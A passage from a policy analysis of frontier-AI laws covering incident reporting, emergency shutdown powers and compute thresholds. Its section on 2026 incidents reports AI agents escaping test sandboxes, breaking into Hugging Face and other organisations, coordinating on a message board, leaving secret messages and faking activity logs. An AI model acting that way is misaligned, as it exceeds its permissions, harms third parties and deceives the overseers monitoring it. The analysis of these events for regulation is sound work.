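European rules also cover much smaller events. Serious incidents include the death of one person, serious harm to property (with no threshold such as $1 billion), and violations of fundamental rights, even without physical harm. If a model led a public agency to unlawfully deny benefits to members of one ethnic group, the developer might have to report it in Europe, but it would not be on California's list of reportable incidents.

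Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary, explains how they can meet that duty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to the Italian outlet Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

### A loss of €500,000

European cybersecurity law requires some businesses to report an incident because of a modest financial loss, but none of the American frontier laws does. The NIS2 directive covers the security of essential and important services. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which the European Commission adopted in October 2024, specific criteria define which incidents cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses must report.

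Under the 2024 regulation, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. A cloud provider with a turnover of €4 million therefore has to report a loss above €200,000. For any company with a turnover above €10 million, the threshold is €500,000. An incident can also be significant for other reasons, such as a death. The company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

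The regulation adds small losses together. If incidents with the same apparent root cause happen at least twice in six months and together meet the financial test, the company must report them as one significant incident. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such rule.

A money trigger works here because the company counts its own loss, which it can roughly estimate within days from the cost of restoring its systems and the sales it missed. An AI developer would have to count the losses of other people, many of them unknown to it. The duty under NIS2 also falls on the business that suffers the incident, so if an AI agent attacked a cloud provider, the provider would have to report the attack, not the agent's developer. To use a European-style money threshold, a frontier law would therefore have to adapt it. The law could, for instance, start the developer's deadline when a victim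 sends the developer a claim above a set amount.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and taken more than 17,000 actions within hours. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion.

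OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual safeguards off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might be storing. They had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test environment or attack another company. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub.

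An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, added details in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

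Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents in July. The French site KultureGeek, in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), explains that a testing partner had misconfigured an exercise, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta has disclosed incidents too, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an episode in May in which agents took over a German website.

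California officials concluded that state law did not require a report of the OpenAI hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. No one had died or been injured, so it did not qualify as a reportable loss of control, and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

Whether the incident fits the entry on deception is harder to decide. This is the only entry that excludes evaluations, and it excludes only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, so the exclusion doesn't cover its evaluation, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes evaluations of that kind. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer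 to subvert its monitoring.

The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the models acted only to get the answers to a test. An official could answer that models able to coordinate an attack and hide it from their developer might do far worse with a different goal. Both positions are arguable. Snow spoke before METR published its findings.

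The vetoed SB 1047 would have been easier to apply. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. People would still have had some of the same argument over "demonstrably increased", but the attack seems to fit the clause well.

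Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the EU won't enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The testing exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June. If the Act applies, a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories of the code must report within five days.

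Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, or possibly in January. So far it has only requested information, and it received the latest answers on 24 November. According to KultureGeek, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were and whether they affected European companies. This suggests that incident reports had not given it a full account. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case may therefore depend more on what the companies did before the incidents than on late reporting. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

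Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it publicly, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. A company with weaker security might never have noticed the break-in, and California law would not clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

### Widening the list

Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to start with reporting criteria focused on a small set of severe harms and widen them as officials gained experience. There is a good case for this, because a new office with few staff can't read thousands of reports, and companies that have to report every fault may stop distinguishing the serious ones. The Office of Emergency Services similarly told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

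But the approach depends on learning from the first reports, and a list can be so narrow that there are none. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said no frontier company's models had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed. The state learned about the gap from a blog post.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued on 18 September, cites AI agents defeating companies' security protocols as part of its background. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order gave experts two months to advise on several changes, including making loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable.

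OpenAI has also asked California to expand the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring is a separate duty from reporting, but companies need it to detect the conduct they would report.

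The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury requirement. Its July 2026 text lists the same four types of incident as SB 53, but it covers any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have been reportable within 72 hours. Minor events might also be reportable, such as a contractor opening the wrong folder or an agent ignoring a stop command for ten seconds. California's attorney general has counted 80 known incidents at OpenAI. An agency could probably handle that many from one company, but the total would grow quickly as developers ran more agents.

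"Loss of control" is also hard to define. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that OpenAI's agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Claude's case is even harder to classify, because a mistake had given it internet access, so it didn't need to break out. Lawyers could argue for months over whether either developer had lost control of its model.

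A trigger based on the result would avoid most of that dispute. A law could require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, regardless of its instructions or whether anyone is hurt. This would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the three organisations that Claude reached and the German website. Outsiders could check fairly easily whether the test was met, because the victim can often confirm the facts. The rule would miss the model that posted on GitHub, unless that also involved unauthorised access. Developers might report escapes of that kind in a quarterly summary.

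### Powers to stop a model

A report gives officials information, not the power to intervene. CSIS wrote in a June 2026 analysis that the "kill switch", a way to shut a model down completely, had lost support since SB 1047, and that none of the newer state bills contained one. Three months later, Newsom's order put the idea back on California's agenda. A kill switch makes a shutdown technically possible, but a law still has to define when officials can make a company use it.

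New York's original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers first judged the risk themselves and did not need the state's approval. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could sue for penalties or a court order. "Unreasonable" is a flexible standard, since a court can weigh the size of a danger against its likelihood and the cost of precautions. But the ban applied to deployment and made an exception for testing, so it would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face. The legislature removed the ban when it amended the act.

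The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore act on a model still in testing. An order would normally also apply to modified versions of the model and to any new model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order through distillation.

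The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, notice can come afterwards. A provisional order served on 1 March would lapse by 15 April. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it but must make new findings each time.

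While a provisional order was the only one in force, courts could review it solely on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a fairly deferential test. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could face ten years in prison.

The bill defines its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself could be years away. A model that might help someone make a weapon in three years would arguably qualify today. The developer would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. The literal reading gives the government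 much broader power to intervene. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a time limit, such as a risk of disaster within the next 90 days.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, uses a similar phrase but reverses the order of events. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Condition | Who acts first | Role of the courts |
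|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed | Releasing the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, by deciding whether to release | Decide if the attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Review final orders afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government, by going to court | Decide before the government can block the model |

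Under all three, a developer can release a model unless somebody objects, whereas a licensing system would require approval before any release.

### Weak evidence and waiting for proof

The argument for letting officials act first is that a pause costs little compared with a catastrophe. Suppose they believe a new model has a 2% chance of contributing to a $50 billion disaster over the next 45 days. The expected loss is $1 billion, so an order holding the model back for that time is worthwhile if it costs $300 million, even though there is a 98% chance that it prevents nothing. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to persuade a judge that a 2% risk is real and that it counts as imminent.

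The weak point is the 2% estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable, and officials have no better method than companies do. If the true figure is 0.2%, the expected loss is $100 million and the order does more harm than good. Officials also have lopsided incentives, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a harmless model they delayed.

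Officials could also misuse the power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, without a published standard. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish one developer or favour another. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this risk by making its emergency procedure the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to put its reasons in writing and notify Congress within three days.

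The amount of proof the government needs to intervene should depend partly on whether a mistake can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, so a court has some time to hear evidence. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, and an order issued the next day would achieve very little. The FRONTIER Act can hold a model back for about six weeks before a company can challenge the evidence in court, while Anthropic's draft could leave the government arguing its case as people download the weights. A short provisional order before the weights are released, with a court hearing within two weeks, seems a better compromise than either bill.

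Existing law can fill the gap, but slowly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

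If Bonta is right about those signs, OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Officials with emergency power to halt the tests could have used it in those weeks only if they had known about the activity, and SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to tell them.

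## How thresholds are updated and how developers can stay below them

Cheaper computing brings fairly ordinary models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let dangerous models stay below the threshold, and catching those would require lowering it. Officials with the power to update the threshold have to decide which problem is worse.

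*Legal Considerations* gives an example from American export controls. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Most AI laws that allow updates let officials change the number in a threshold but not the quantity it measures.

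### Who can change the number

The European Commission has the broadest power to update thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend them by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers in an existing law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block it within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

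The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the 10^25 threshold by early December 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In October, its research centre published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews and a method for adjusting the threshold.

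The EU can update its threshold faster than California can, but so far it has not done so. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

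In California, the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass as a bill. If legislators acted on the first report in September 2027, the new figure would normally apply from January 2028. At the rate of improvement that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 60% in the year between the report and the new figure taking effect.

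An earlier, more flexible draft would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July text. The attorney general would have had to favour definitions that developers could apply before training and that outsiders could verify. The attorney general could not have added poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, even if they posed a substantial catastrophic risk, and could only have sent the legislature a proposal in such cases. By September the whole power had been removed, and the committee lists its removal among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

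Illinois follows California's final approach at a slower pace. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as engrossed before final passage, requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029. The report may recommend changes to the act, but this version gives the agency no power to make them.

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider factors including advances in algorithmic efficiency. This instruction is odd because better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

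| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament or Council can object |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Could not change the $100 million cost test |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general, by yearly regulation | Could not add poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier |
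| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | Legislature | Yearly agency report from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Increases only; at least 180 days' notice |

### Legal limits on American agencies

A federal agency with the power to update a definition still has to follow a slow procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, publish the final rule, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules.

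An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department used this exception in October 2023 to waive the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline in the statute. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the normal procedure and then a wait of at least 180 days. If the rulemaking took a year, a new threshold would apply about 18 months after the proposal.

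Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a statute. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judge.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. A federal statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would compare the two definitions and choose the one that better fits the statute.

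A statute that covered models "similar to" the best models of 2024, without specifying who sets the numerical threshold, would be open to the same kind of lawsuit. *Loper Bright* matters much less where Congress has explicitly told an agency to set the number, as the FRONTIER Act would for threshold increases.

Two constitutional doctrines limit how much power Congress can give agencies. One, the nondelegation doctrine, forbids Congress to give away its legislative power, but for now a statute only needs an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws under the doctrine in only two decisions, both in 1935. A stricter version has some support on the Court. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details.

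The major questions doctrine is the more immediate problem. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency has needed clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The department adjusts a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that is highly capable but needs little training compute. A court sceptical of regulation could find that Congress never clearly authorised that test.

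These doctrines protect small changes better than large ones. An agency with explicit authority over a compute figure can probably move it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. Its legal position is much weaker if it replaces compute with another measure, which is the change that matters most if compute stops indicating how dangerous a model is. The doctrines also apply only to federal agencies, so California law would have governed the attorney general's power in the July draft of SB 53.

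### Speed against predictability

Developers have a reasonable interest in stable thresholds. A company may commit money to chips a year before a training run, and a lower threshold in the meantime could bring duties it hadn't planned for. Legislators also answer to voters, while an agency official who changes the threshold can bring dozens of companies under a law that nobody voted to apply to them. The FRONTIER Act's one-way power would prevent this second problem, because an official could only release companies from duties. But the act would also miss a growing number of capable, cheaply trained models each year until Congress intervened.

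The power to update thresholds also attracts lobbying. France and Germany asked for a higher European threshold to help local firms, a reason largely unrelated to how dangerous those firms' models are.

One alternative is a definition that adjusts itself. *Legal Considerations* describes an "epistemic" test, which would cover models that regulators don't yet understand. American chemical law already works this way, treating any substance missing from an official list as new. Models would leave the frontier category as regulators became familiar with them, but someone would still need discretion to decide when a model was familiar enough. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a "dynamic" definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That would follow the technology more closely, but it requires a broad grant of power,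 the kind most exposed to a major questions challenge.

A narrower power seems more likely to survive. Congress could let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold within a range, say 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and require that each change apply only to training that starts at least six months later. Elected legislators would still choose the range, the harms the law covers and the duties it imposes, and a company would know the rule for each training run before starting it.

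### Building on someone else's model

Even an up-to-date threshold can miss models if developers can arrange their work to stay below it. This can happen without bad intentions, because many of the techniques are ordinary ways to save money.

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to start from a model that another company has trained. Suppose one laboratory releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company improves it with another 4 × 10^25. The state definitions count both the original run and later modifications, so the total is 1.3 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. It's less clear whether either company is its frontier developer. California's definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations by itself. The Illinois text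 lacks those words, which makes it easier to argue that the second company is covered.

The Illinois wording could also be too broad. A consultancy that uses 10^21 operations to adapt an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 might count as having trained a frontier model. Opponents of the bill made this point about small companies that adapt other firms' models, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

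Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the figure and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

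The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses, but its allowance grows with the original model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company could add about 1.2 × 10^25 without becoming a provider. That is more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. SB 1047 instead used a fixed figure, which doesn't grow with the original model but also needs updating. It treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

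The original developer can't use the one-third rule to start a new count. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the EU guidelines treat anything the developer does to the model after the main training run, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model.

### Distillation and other savings

Distillation avoids the modification rules because the smaller model is new. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing a trained model, through distillation or similar methods, can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They propose that regulators apply a multiplier to account for this reduction. A distilled model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 operations could then count as 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

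They suggest similar corrections for other techniques:

- **Fine-tuning.** They find a statistically significant gain in performance, of about 2%, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that Biden's executive order, which was unclear on the point, count fine-tuning above 15%. The state laws now count all of it.
- **Expansion.** A developer can enlarge a model it has already trained and continue from there, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. An expanded model that took 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore match one that took between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 from scratch.
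- **Longer answers.** Within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation to answer each query can make up for about 100 times less training.

The estimates are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Multipliers would also make compute thresholds much harder to apply. Two experts could disagree about whether a particular distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three or ten, and whether the law applied would depend on which figure was used. The computation a model uses to produce answers is even harder to include, because users determine much of it after release.

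A law could fix this without a multiplier by covering any model trained in substantial part on a frontier model's outputs. The FRONTIER Act applies nearly that rule to emergency orders but not to coverage. A coverage rule of this kind would need a minimum size so that it didn't cover small research models trained on a chatbot's answers.

### Affiliates and disputed counts

A company could also divide a training run among its subsidiaries, with one doing the first 7 × 10^25 operations and another the remaining 6 × 10^25. Illinois law addresses this most clearly, because it defines "person" to include a group of people or companies "acting in concert". In the EU, the provider of a jointly developed model is typically the project's coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself, according to Freshfields.

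Moving revenue to a sister company is harder, since the state laws and the FRONTIER Act all add affiliates' revenue together. But the federal bill's July text seems to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Illinois avoids the problem by covering control "directly or indirectly". A court would probably count directly owned subsidiaries under the federal bill anyway, but adding Illinois's wording would remove the doubt.

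Other disputes would be about how much compute was used. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware estimate depends on the chips' average speed during training. For example, 5,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations a second might run for 60 days. At an average of 38% of their maximum speed, they would perform 9.8 × 10^24 operations, and the model would fall below the European threshold. At 40%, they would perform 1.04 × 10^25, and the model would exceed it.

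Developers and regulators can also disagree about when a developer should have known that its model would exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues say that the EU's notice rule should define "reasonable certainty" more clearly. They propose that a developer notify the Commission when it commits resources to pre-training. This would make it harder for a company to plan a run just below the threshold and discover late that it had gone over.

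### Whether developers have done this

There is little evidence on whether developers deliberately stay below the thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could do so, but not what any company has done. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that the European threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fit under it without making them any safer. Her prediction about incentives would be hard to confirm from outside, because developers often keep their compute figures secret and may choose a smaller training run simply because it is cheaper.

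The incentive to stay below a threshold is probably weak for the leading developers under current law. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to make it worse just to avoid publishing a safety framework. The incentive would be stronger for a mid-sized company close to the threshold, and for all developers if the law began to require licensing or expensive audits.

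Chip makers have already responded this way to export controls. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing power but a data speed of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the limit. The government changed the test in October 2023. The case shows that a company can redesign a product around a published number within weeks, while an agency that already had the power to change the rule took about a year to respond. But Nvidia had a whole market to lose, and AI developers might not do the same just to avoid paperwork.

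## How enacted and proposed laws combine the triggers

Most laws on frontier models combine training compute with other tests that determine how heavy a developer's duties are, when it must report an incident, and when officials can step in.

| Law or bill | Coverage trigger | Harm threshold | Reporting trigger | Intervention trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or capabilities that match the leading models, or designation by the Commission | Systemic risk, with no figure | Serious incidents, including a single death | Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate" | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
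| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Four listed kinds of incident, within 15 days | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Similar list, within 72 hours | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
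| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Similar list, within 72 hours | None | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions; separate duties for high-impact uses | No figure | Developer submits the results of its risk management to the science ministry | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | In force |
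| FRONTIER Act (tests from the July text) | More than 10^26 operations; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Nearly the same as California | Four listed kinds of incident, within 72 hours | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, under revision |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | – | – | Any release needs approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | – | – | Model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
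| Anthropic's draft | More than 10^25 operations, probably with a financial test | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages | Evaluator finds an imminent listed risk | Government shows a court an imminent risk of that size | Private draft, under revision |

The dashes mark tests that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) doesn't describe in its comparison of the bills before Congress. It also gives no compute or revenue figure for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

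How a law combines its tests can matter as much as the tests themselves. California joins compute and revenue with "and", so a developer must meet both before it has to write a safety framework. The EU joins compute, capability and designation with "or", so any one of them is enough. Anthropic's federal framework covers developers that have a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and either high AI revenue or high research spending. Requiring both compute and revenue exempts companies that happen to meet one test, such as a retailer with billions in sales and a small model. It also exempts a developer whose model used too little compute, even if testing shows the model is dangerous.

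South Korea's Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose serious and widespread risks. A developer near the threshold therefore has more room than it would in California to argue that the law doesn't cover its system. The stakes are low for now, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. Under the decree, a foreign AI company has a separate duty to appoint a local representative if any one of three figures is high enough: its total revenue, its AI revenue or its number of daily Korean users.

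### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, and by August it had divided the AI industry. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) reported the arguments while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, said that providers of a general-purpose technology couldn't really know what the bill expected of them. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, considered it well intentioned but ill informed. Elon Musk supported it.

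Anthropic asked for the bill to be changed so that the state could seek penalties only after harm had happened. In August, legislators largely adopted this change, limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. They left the coverage trigger at 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message criticised that trigger. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

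These objections imply opposite changes to the law. The first implies that it should cover more models, including small ones with dangerous abilities, most naturally through a capability test. The second implies that it should exempt large models when people use them for harmless things, which calls for a test based on use. Both are fair criticisms of a compute threshold, but a law that met both would differ from SB 1047 in much more than the number used as the threshold.

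A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no test based on capability or use. It differed mainly in its duties, which no longer included outside audits or a ban on risky releases. Covering a harmless model by mistake therefore places less of a burden on its developer, which partly answers the second objection. The law doesn't address the first objection, because it still excludes small, specialised models.

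Newsom had promised not to wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, but his record on high-risk settings is mixed. He signed the companion chatbot law. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated decisions, partly because the state privacy agency's rules already addressed some of the same issues.

### SB 53 on its way through the legislature

After the veto, state bills on frontier AI focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The bills it compares, from California, New York and Michigan, all required major developers to publish safety and security protocols.

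Wiener's SB 53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the transparency duties in July, after the experts Newsom had consulted published their report. An Assembly committee then added the revenue test, and legislators raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million in September. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue would have needed a full safety framework under the July threshold but has only the lighter duties under the final one.

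The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill and complained, among other things, that it focused on large developers and left out others whose models could also cause catastrophes. Newsom had raised a similar objection to SB 1047. The legislature instead narrowed the bill further by raising the revenue threshold. It also removed the attorney general's power to update the definitions and a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030.

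### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test based on compute costs instead of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul's office proposed replacing most of the text with California's. Hochul signed the act that December after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. The sponsors kept some differences from California's law, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

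Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original act. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced it would campaign against the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The federal government was also applying pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

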